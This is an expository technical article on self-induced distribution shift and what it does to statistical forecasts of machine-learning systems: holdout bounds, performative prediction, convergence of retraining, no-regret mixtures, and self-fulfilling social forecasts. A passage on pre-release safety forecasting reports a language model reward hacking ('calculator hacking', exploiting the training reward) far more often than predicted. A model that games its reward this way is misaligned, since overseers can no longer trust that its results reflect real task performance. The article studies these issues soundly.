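# Self-induced distribution shift and the validity of statistical forecasts about learning systems

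## How a learning system changes the data it is judged on

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning system encounters that the system itself causes through its predictions, actions or training. It makes the system's future behavior harder to predict. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, so engineers cannot determine its reliability from a specification. Instead, they test it on a sample of cases and infer how it will perform on later ones. This inference is a statistical forecast, whether expressed as a failure rate, an interval or a curve extended into the future. For example, a bank might find that its credit model was wrong on 5% of last year's loans and plan for the same error rate next year. That plan is reasonable as long as next year's loans resemble last year's. But the bank uses the model's scores to set interest rates, which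 affect who can repay, so using the model can itself change the loan outcomes it is judged on.

### The ordinary forecast and its assumption

Engineers usually set some of their data aside, train the model on the rest, measure its error rate on the data they set aside, and expect about the same rate in use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method and says it rests on the hope that the test set will serve as a fresh sample.

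Where the hope is justified, the guarantee is strong. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, gives it in its simplest form. Suppose the m test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and independent of the training data too. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the test cases + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With 10,000 test cases and δ at 5%, the last term is about 0.014, so a model that errs on 3% of the test cases has a true error rate of at most about 4.4%. The formula is the same for any kind of model and any subject matter, but its validity depends on how the test cases were obtained.

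Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, stresses that the procedure infers a model's future error rather than measuring it. The inference is safe when investigators control how the data are collected and sample from the population they care about. Much modern data is not collected this way. A recommender's log holds users' reactions to items the recommender selected, and past recommendations influence what it shows next. Investigators, however, want to know how well it would predict a user's opinion of any item.

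The assumption has two parts, independence and a single fixed distribution, and either can fail alone. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that researchers who try many models on one test set and keep the best scorer will underestimate its error, sometimes substantially. The population has not changed, but the chosen model is no longer independent of the test set.

Some forecasts need only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If 99 past errors and one future error are exchangeable, the future error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, ties aside.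 But if the 99 date from before the release of a model that alters its surroundings and the hundredth from after, their joint probability depends on their order, and the 1 in 100 figure is no longer justified.

### Shift from outside and shift from within

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives later. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), which describes how often different inputs occur. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which describes how outcomes depend on inputs. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate both with hospitals. A triage system may change which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms indicate, which is covariate shift. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted, and so triggers follow-up care that keeps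 them well, produces concept shift because patients with the same record are now readmitted less often.

It also matters whether the distribution has moved beyond its old support, the set of cases it could produce before. If the new cases fall within the old support, the old data contain some examples like them, and a statistician can reweight those examples to match the new mix. If the new cases fall outside it, the old data contain no such examples to reweight. For that situation, *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) offers upper and lower bounds instead of a single estimate, and even the bounds need an assumption about how smoothly outcomes vary from case to case.

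*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes shifts that a learning system causes from shifts that would have happened anyway. It calls the first kind "auto-induced", where others write "self-induced". Its example of the second kind is a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The snow would have fallen without the predictor, so the shift is not self-induced. A shift is self-induced if the data would not have changed had nobody deployed the system.

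In practice the answer is usually "partly". Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t as a blend,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t,

where θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ), the distribution map, gives the data that deploying the model produces, and P_t is whatever the outside world supplies. The weight α_t runs from 0, where all the shift is the model's doing, to 1, where none of it is. The split matters to a forecaster because P_t is the same whichever model the developer releases, while D(θ) differs from one candidate to the next. Data collected under the old model can therefore be a perfect sample and still be a sample of the wrong thing.

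### Three routes to self-induced shift

The first way a learning system changes its data is by influencing people and institutions. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky, and the rate makes default more likely. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues add a second effect that they consider harder to fix. Customers who learn how the model scores them may rearrange their finances to get a better score, and the correlations in the historical data then stop holding. Conditioning the prediction on the interest rate could deal with the first effect but not the second.

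Reactions of this kind can push the outcome towards the prediction or away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each. A video recommender prominently displays what it expects a visitor to like, and so gets the click. A traffic service reports that a road is empty, and drivers then fill it. Because a prediction can help cause the outcome it is judged on, a good accuracy record is weak evidence of a good system. Fybish and Susnjak give the case of a hospital model that predicts a patient's death, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

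The second way a learning system changes its data requires no reaction from anyone. An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing them, usually a probability for each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that rewarded actions become more probable. Each adjustment changes what the agent does next, and therefore what data it collects. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that letting a model pick its next data point is enough to cause shift, and the effect can build up over many rounds. One of their test problems is simulated protein design, where the choice of the next protein depends on all the results so far. A protein's properties do not depend on why somebody tested it, so the shift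 is purely covariate. Similarly, a bank that lends only to applicants its model approves never finds out whether the others would have repaid.

The third way a learning system changes its data is through training itself. In self-play, an agent practises against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents change whenever it does. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares several choices of training opponent in a card game. An agent trained against its own current policy scored 90.1% against a random player, 64.8% against a greedy one and 43.5% against a fixed rule-based strategy called Smart. An agent trained against earlier saved versions of itself scored slightly lower against all three. Because the first agent's score varied so much between opponents, a forecast of its results has to specify the opponent.

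Tasks can shift in the same way as opponents. An adaptive curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that a person or program chooses or generates based on the learner's current performance. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it as a path through a space of tasks, created during training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model both proposes problems and solves them, with no outside data. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises such a loop. A proposer writes small programs with inputs, a computer runs them to get the true answers, a filter decides which problems enter the training pool, and a solver practises on the pool. The proposer's reward rises with how hard its problems are for the current solver. A solver in such a loop could improve steadily while its success rate on the pool stayed the same.

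Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment from data it encounters or produces, can combine all these routes. Users adapt to the system, its actions determine which cases are logged, and the log becomes its next training set.

### A failure rate that rises though no action becomes riskier

To see the effect of a changed policy, suppose an agent handles many similar cases, and in each it either takes action B or does something else. B fails 20% of the time and everything else fails 0.5% of the time. At first the agent takes B in 1% of cases. It then learns to take B in half of them, perhaps because B earns more reward when it works.

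| | Share of cases with B | Failures through B | Failures through other actions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1% | 0.2% | 0.495% | about 0.7% |
| After learning | 50% | 10% | 0.25% | about 10% |

The overall rate rises nearly fifteenfold, even though B and everything else are exactly as dangerous as before. The holdout formula does not detect this rise. Applied to 10,000 cases from before the change, it puts the failure rate at no more than about 2.1%. A million such cases would lower that ceiling to about 0.8%, so more data from before the change would only make the forecaster more confident in a figure that no longer applies.

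Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the log records. If it includes the action among the inputs, only the mix of inputs has changed. If it includes only the situation and the result, the same situations now lead to failure more often, which looks like concept shift. An auditor who has the logged actions and knows that the new policy will take B half the time can estimate the new failure rate of 10% in advance. The estimate will be rough, because 10,000 old cases contain only about 100 uses of B and about 20 failures among them, so the new overall rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 14%. If the old policy had never taken B, the logged failure rate would be 0.5%, and the log would contain no information about B's risk.

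### Shift that designers want

Some of these shifts are intended. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the intended effect still complicates training and evaluating the model. Reinforcement learning is meant to change what an agent does and encounters. Whether a learner might benefit from causing shifts that its designers do not want is a separate question. With either kind of shift, a forecaster must ask whether a forecast made beforehand still holds afterwards.

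### Four kinds of forecast

The risk to a forecast depends on what it predicts. The simplest forecasts predict an unchanged model's error rate on the next cases. They can fail when people react to the model or when the model selects its own cases.

A forecast can also concern the failure rate of a changed policy, as in the action B example. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) attempted this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, first in these replies and then in real traffic after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in only 11 of the 20 categories than a naive forecast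 that every rate would stay the same. However, it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones where a forecast is useful. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a way of exploiting the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Self-induced shift was probably not the main cause of the forecast errors. Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment to separate errors due to different conversations from errors due to an unrealistic simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two successive models in one product, and regenerating a single reply cannot capture how users adapt over the rest of a conversation.

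Developers also forecast performance after more training. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues) describes a company that wants to predict how a language model it has not yet built will score, based on the computing power, amount of text and model size it plans to use. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of smaller or earlier systems and extends it. When the learner generates its own opponents or tasks, the extended part of the curve covers training on different data from the part used for the fit.

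Behaviour that nobody has yet seen is the hardest to forecast. A query that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that probability for each query in a small test, then extrapolate from how the largest values grow as the test gets bigger. In their misuse experiments, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They explicitly assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers in the misuse tests do not adapt to the model's replies. A trial release can supply more realistic queries, but Jones and colleagues concede that it does not address shifts over time.

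## When repeated retraining settles

Organisations usually deal with distribution shift by retraining. They collect fresh data, fit a new model, deploy it and repeat. If the old model caused the shift, the new one will cause another, and the process may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the bank example above, derived conditions under which it does. Their result matters for forecasting because a loss measured on the last round's data is a good forecast for the next round if the new model produces roughly the same data distribution as the old one.

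### Stable and optimal models

In their framework a loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model with parameters θ on a single case z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the model's own data, which the distribution map D(θ) describes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ affects both the loss and the data, a developer could aim for either a performatively optimal model or a performatively stable one. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. If G(θ) is the model that best fits D(θ), retraining follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), and the stable models are the fixed points of G, where G(θ) = θ.

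Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can deploy one model, refit it on the resulting data and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. μ is the bias that exists regardless of the forecast, and ε is the strength of the feedback from forecast to coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

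Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The best fit to data gathered under θ is μ + εθ, so each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. A developer who starts from θ = 0, which forecasts 50% for every toss, gets 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. The sequence converges to the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. A developer who treated the original data as fixed would have stopped at 0.2.

The expected loss of a model with parameter θ, on data gathered under an earlier parameter θ′, is ¼ − 2θ(μ + εθ′) + θ². This gives both the loss a developer would forecast from the previous round's data and the loss that follows deployment:

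| Retraining | New θ | Forecast loss | Realised loss | Forecast minus realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 | 0.0160 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.1924 | 0.1886 | 0.0038 |
| Third | 0.248 | 0.1885 | 0.1877 | 0.0008 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

These figures include no sampling error, so a developer with unlimited data would still have forecast 0.21 and observed 0.194. The forecast error shrinks only because the model changes less with each retraining.

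With ε = 0.2 the feedback is self-fulfilling, since a forecast of heads makes heads more likely, and the forecasts of loss are too high. With ε = −0.2 a forecast of heads makes heads less likely. The first retraining again gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast loss of 0.21, but the realised loss is 0.226, so the forecast was too low. The next retraining lowers θ to 0.16, and the forecast is slightly too high (0.2244 against 0.2218). The error depends on the sign of the feedback and on which way the model has just moved. Under negative feedback the model overshoots, so the errors alternate in sign.

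The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. Its performative risk is 0.1833, a little below the stable model's 0.1875. The optimal model is overconfident because, when X = +1, it forecasts heads with probability 83% but heads comes up about 77% of the time. The stable model forecasts 75%, which matches how often heads comes up when it is deployed. The optimal model still has lower risk because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who deployed the optimal model and then retrained on its data would move to 0.267, then on towards the stable value of 0.25, and lose the reduction in risk.

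### Why weak feedback lets retraining converge

The coin settles because its feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general under three conditions, each with a number attached:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. If the parameters move by a distance r, the data move by at most εr. The distance between two datasets here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
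- The loss is β-smooth. If a data point or the parameters move by r, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the parameters) changes by at most βr.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that as a function of the parameters it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature γ.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model. Retraining approaches it from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ.

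The proof compares two developers who start from models a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the gradients of their expected losses differ by at most βεr. Because the loss has curvature γ, this difference moves its minimum by at most βεr/γ, which is ρr. After one retraining the two models are therefore at most ρr apart, and after t retrainings at most ρᵗr. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a map with this property, called a contraction, has a single fixed point and that repeating the map from any starting point converges to it.

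In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, and the distance to 0.25 falls by a factor of exactly five each round. Convergence is slow when ρ is close to 1. Reducing the distance from 0.25 to below 0.001 takes four rounds at ρ = 0.2 and about 550 at ρ = 0.99. Most organisations release fewer models than that in a decade. The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' result requires ρ below ½ and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data.

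The conditions guarantee that retraining settles, but it can also settle without them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when people adjusted only a little, and diverged when they adjusted a lot. A version that takes one small gradient step per round also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the values tried met the theory's condition for it. The records were real but the reactions were simulated, so the experiment shows how conservative the theorem is but provides little evidence about how strongly real borrowers react.

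### Convergence to a bad model

Repeated retraining can settle on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how fast the loss can change as the data change. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that L is often so large that the bound is uninformative. They construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

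In a numerical version of their construction, the model is a single number θ between −10 and 10. Deploying it produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and the loss is 30 − θz + θ²/2, where the 30 only keeps the losses positive. Since ρ is 0.75, the theorem applies and retraining converges. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so the limit is 0. The performative risk is 30 − θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0.

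Suppose the developer starts at θ = 8, with a loss of 14, and forecasts from the data that moving to 6 would cut the loss to 12. The developer moves, and the loss rises to 21. The forecast from the new data is that moving to 4.5 would cut the loss to 19.9, but after that move it rises to 24.9. Each further retraining is also forecast to lower the loss but raises it, until the model settles at a loss of 30. The lowest available loss was 5, at either end of the range. The forecasts are accurate by the end, so a developer who judged the system by whether its losses matched its forecasts would conclude that retraining had worked.

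The trouble arises here when ρ is between ½ and 1. Miller and colleagues prove that when ρ is below ½, and under an extra condition on how the data respond to intermediate models, the performative risk is convex, so a developer can search for its minimum directly. For some simple responses, in which the model shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex however strong the feedback is. They recommend estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model that does best on the estimated responses. Unlike retraining, this would also let a forecaster make predictions for a model nobody has deployed yet. The accuracy of those predictions depends on the estimated map, which the developer can learn only by deploying different models.

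### When retraining never settles

If the distribution map can jump, a stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, with squared loss. The outcome is always 0 if θ is ½ or more, and always 1 if θ is below ½. A developer who deploys 1 sees only zeros and retrains to 0, then sees only ones and retrains to 1, and the cycle repeats for ever. In every round the forecast loss is 0 and the realised loss is 1, the largest possible.

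The example is artificial, but jumps are common. They occur whenever somebody acts on a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. A small change in the model can then move a pupil across the cutoff and change the outcome a lot.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. If the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, the model can flip between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is. A loss with a sharp kink can produce similar flipping. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is always 1 + εθ, then at ε = 1 the outcome stays one unit above θ however often the model is retrained, and at ε > 1 θ diverges to infinity.

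Even under strong feedback, a stable model exists if the loss is continuous and convex, the map has finite sensitivity and the parameters are bounded. Finding it can be hard, though, even with a cleverer procedure than plain retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist, but the proof that it exists doesn't provide a quick way to find it. The best-known member is the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

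The proof recasts fixed-point problems as searches for stable models. With a suitable quadratic loss, the best fit to the data is the data point itself, so retraining turns θ into g(θ), where g describes how the world responds. A stable model is then a fixed point of g. Since g could encode almost any fixed-point problem, a fast method for finding stable models would also solve those problems quickly. The problem remains hard even when g is a linear function plus a constant, provided each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Hard cases also exist when ρ is only slightly above 1. For an accuracy of 0.001, they exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

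Anagnostides and colleagues add a lower bound that does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation. If a procedure can learn about the world only by querying what retraining would return from a given set of parameters, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Both results concern the worst case. They show that no general method is guaranteed to find an answer quickly, not that a particular bank or video platform faces a hard problem.

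### Strong feedback with a simple structure

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming more about how the world responds. His example is a video platform that, like the recommender described earlier, promotes what it expects visitors to watch. He supposes that average watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is something independent of the model, such as the video's quality, and f is the platform's own prediction. The developer retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

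fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ).

Retraining converges whenever 1 + δ exceeds the size of β, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The limit is a multiple of f*, so the ranking of the videos comes to reflect their quality even if the platform's influence was much larger at the start. This is consistent with the hardness result because Hardt places no limits on the predictions, which reduces finding a stable model to solving a linear equation.

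Hardt says that the ranking is preserved but the absolute numbers are not. With α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 6, the prediction settles at 0.25f*, while actual watch time settles at 1.75f*, seven times as much. In this model, the penalty always makes the settled prediction too low by a factor of 1 + δ. A forecaster who knows δ can correct for this, but one who reads the prediction as expected watch time will badly underestimate it.

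Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. In Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, with δ = 6, a video of quality 1 and feedback 3 settles at 0.25, while a better video of quality 1.2 and feedback 1 settles at 0.2. The order is permanently reversed because the platform promotes one kind of video more heavily.

Hardt's most useful result for a forecaster is a way to measure the feedback. Each change in the model is β/(1 + δ) times the change before it, so two retrainings are enough to work out β. In the coin example, there is no penalty and θ moved by 0.2 and then by 0.04, so the ratio of 0.2 is the feedback strength ε. From that, the developer can calculate the stable value of 0.25 and the optimal value of 0.333 without retraining again. This works only if nothing else is changing, because if the environment is also drifting independently, the ratio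 combines both effects.

The same arithmetic applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If each round trains only on new data, a tenth of it real text and the rest written by the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round, to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds to it in the same proportions, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in each round, so these figures leave out the sampling errors that can accumulate when models train on their own output.

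### Mixtures of models

A more general way around the hardness result is to use more than one model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the operator keep a list of models and draw one at random each time. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the models generated by any no-regret algorithm form a stable mixture. This holds for any distribution map, even if the map is discontinuous or the feedback is arbitrarily strong.

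An online learning algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. This guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when the data come from a population that reacts to the model.

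The proof takes a few lines. Fix any rival model θ′. In round t the algorithm deploys θₜ, and one case zₜ arrives from D(θₜ). Let the observed gap be the loss of θₜ on that case minus the loss of θ′ on it, and let the expected gap be the average of this difference over D(θₜ). Then

average expected gap = average of (expected gap − observed gap) + average observed gap.

The last term is at most the regret divided by T, by the definition of regret. The middle term is due only to chance. The algorithm fixes θₜ before the case arrives, so whatever happened in earlier rounds, the observed gap's deviation from the expected gap averages zero. The running total of these deviations is a martingale, and its average over the T rounds tends to zero as T grows. The argument does not require D(θₜ) to resemble D(θₜ₋₁).

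When the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, is one algorithm that qualifies. In the example with the jump at ½, a developer who starts at 1 then deploys 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½, which happens to be the optimal model. The loss per round approaches ¼, whereas retraining on only the latest batch gave a loss of 1 every round. For the coin, with one toss per round, the theorem guarantees that after 1,000 rounds the mixture is on average within about 0.018 of the best fixed model on the same data.

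A thousand rounds is a lot if each requires releasing a new model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen releases a year. They give a different procedure that needs on the order of *d*·log(1/*a*) deployments to come within *a* of stability, where *d* is the number of parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. For a model with ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, this means tens of deployments instead of thousands, ignoring constants. The procedure doesn't reduce the number of deployments for a network with billions of parameters, because the count grows in proportion to *d*.

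The same paper shows that randomising is unnecessary if feedback is weak enough (ρ at most 1) and the other conditions of the original theorem hold. The operator can then average the parameters of the models that this procedure returns, and the average is itself a stable model. The paper also shows that the loss must be convex. Suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which rewards wrong predictions, and the outcome z always equals the prediction. Then every mixture on the range from 0 to 1 does worse than some fixed model by at least ¼. Neural networks generally have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

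### Several learners and environments with memory

Real systems often share their environment. For example, several navigation apps affect the same traffic, so each one's data depend on what the others recommend. In an earlier analysis, Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges in such cases if the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values is below 1. This condition gets harder to meet as learners join. If each has ρ = 0.2, at most 24 learners can satisfy it.

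Farina and Perdomo remove the condition. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, the record of the models they deployed in each round forms a stable mixture, meaning that no learner could have lowered its average loss by switching to one fixed model. All the learners' models must be drawn from the same round, because they may have become correlated. If one navigation app tends to favour the motorway when another favours the back roads, drawing each app's model independently would produce traffic that never occurred.

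The original framework also assumes that the environment has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as responding to each model as though that model were the first ever deployed. A music service is an exception, since what people enjoy today depends on years of recommendations. Earlier work assumed a particular form of memory, for instance that each round's data are a blend of the previous round's data and the current model's effect. Farina and Perdomo allow the data in round t to depend in any way on all the models deployed up to then, and the same martingale argument still works. But the conclusion is weaker, because such an environment may never approach any limit. The theorem shows only that, averaged over the rounds that took place, no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the same data.

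### What stability gives a forecaster

The martingale half of the proof supports one forecast. If the environment has no memory and the operator will keep drawing models at random from the list, the average loss recorded so far estimates the mixture's future loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard martingale bound has the same form as the holdout formula, with the number of rounds in place of the number of test cases, and it holds even if the data shifted in every round. The algorithm doesn't need to have low regret, but the operator must have scored each model on the case that followed its deployment.

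An operator who stops drawing models at random and deploys one from the list loses that protection. In the example with the jump, the pooled record contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, so a forecaster would expect ones half the time. But every outcome is 0 if the operator deploys ½, and 1 if the operator deploys a model just below ½. The 50% forecast is right for the mixture but wrong for each model in it. Most organisations want a forecast for the single version they are about to release, for which the pooled record can be misleading.

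Stability does not guarantee a low loss either. The test for stability compares the deployed models with an alternative on the data that the deployed models produced, but the alternative would have produced different data if deployed. In the construction by Miller and colleagues, the model at θ = 0 is stable because every alternative has a higher loss on the data it generates, yet every alternative would have a lower loss in use. An organisation using that model would see accurate forecasts and no reason to retrain. It could discover the better models only by deploying one that performs worse on its existing data.

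## Whether a forecast that changes its target can be accurate

A performatively stable model makes forecasts that match the outcomes it helps produce. Long before machine learning, social scientists disagreed about whether a published forecast, such as a predicted price or election result, could match the outcome after people read it and acted on it.

### The dispute over published forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 book that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) quotes his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will expect it and wait for him there. Holmes should therefore get off earlier, but Moriarty should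 expect that too. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, because many people are guessing about one another at once.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, replied with mathematical proofs. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people react to it. A public forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*. The 1954 papers show that such a forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded.

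Suppose the forecast P is a single number, and both P and the resulting outcome R(P) lie between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, so R(P) − P is zero or positive at P = 0. A forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so the difference is zero or negative at P = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some P in this range, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several numbers.

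Suppose a radio station announces a probability P that a road will be jammed, and drivers respond so that the true probability is 1 − P. If the station announces 90%, the true figure is 10%. If it then announces 10%, the true figure is 90%, and the station can keep correcting itself forever. This is Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions. It shows only that correcting the last error is a bad way to look for an accurate forecast, since an announcement of 50% would have been right.

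Some forecasts bring about what they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to make it true. A bank run is the usual example. Suppose that when a newspaper puts a bank's chance of failure at P, depositors react so that the true chance is 3P² − 2P³. Then forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are all correct. The fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but a forecaster who can choose among several correct forecasts is partly deciding what happens. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion in a model of "trackers", who do whatever they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where no correct private one does.

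The proof fails if R can jump, as it does when somebody acts only if the forecast passes a cutoff. Some forecast will always miss by no more than the size of the jump, so small jumps matter little. An election result can change only by whole votes, which makes no practical difference in a large electorate. A policy that halves the outcome once a forecast passes some level is a more serious problem.

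Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that this requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own P*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. In his 1976 critique of economic modelling, Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can stop holding under another, because people adapt to the policy they expect. Similarly, an R estimated while few people trusted the forecaster may be wrong once many do.

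### Learning to be calibrated by trial

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who makes many forecasts and learns from the results needs neither continuity nor knowledge of R. For each person, the forecaster sees features x, issues a forecast p between 0 and 1, and observes the outcome y. The outcome can depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously, and the forecaster may choose p partly at random.

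Perdomo's standard of accuracy uses a collection C of tests. Each test c assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features and forecast. The forecaster is performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, if

|E[c(x, p) · (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where the average is over outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions have influenced. If the only test is c = 1, forecasts need to match outcomes only on average, which is the standard that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used. Another test might equal 1 for smokers whose forecast is 30% and 0 for everyone else. Passing it means that about 30% of those smokers have the outcome.

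Being right on average is a very weak standard. A forecaster of yes-or-no outcomes can meet it by forecasting 0 whenever the forecasts so far add up to more than the outcomes, and 1 otherwise. The two totals then never differ by more than 1, however people react. After 1,000 forecasts, the average forecast is within 0.001 of the average outcome, even though the forecasts contain no information about anyone.

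Perdomo uses an algorithm called K29, by Vovk and colleagues, which extends this trick to richer tests. Before each forecast, K29 computes a sum of its past errors, y − p, weighted by how similar each past case is to the new one. The similarity depends partly on the forecast, so the sum changes with p. K29 picks a p that makes the sum zero. If there is none, it forecasts 1 when the sum is positive for every p and 0 when it is negative for every p. Either way, the next error cannot reinforce the accumulated ones. The square of the combined error therefore grows no faster than the number of rounds T, so the combined error grows no faster than √T.

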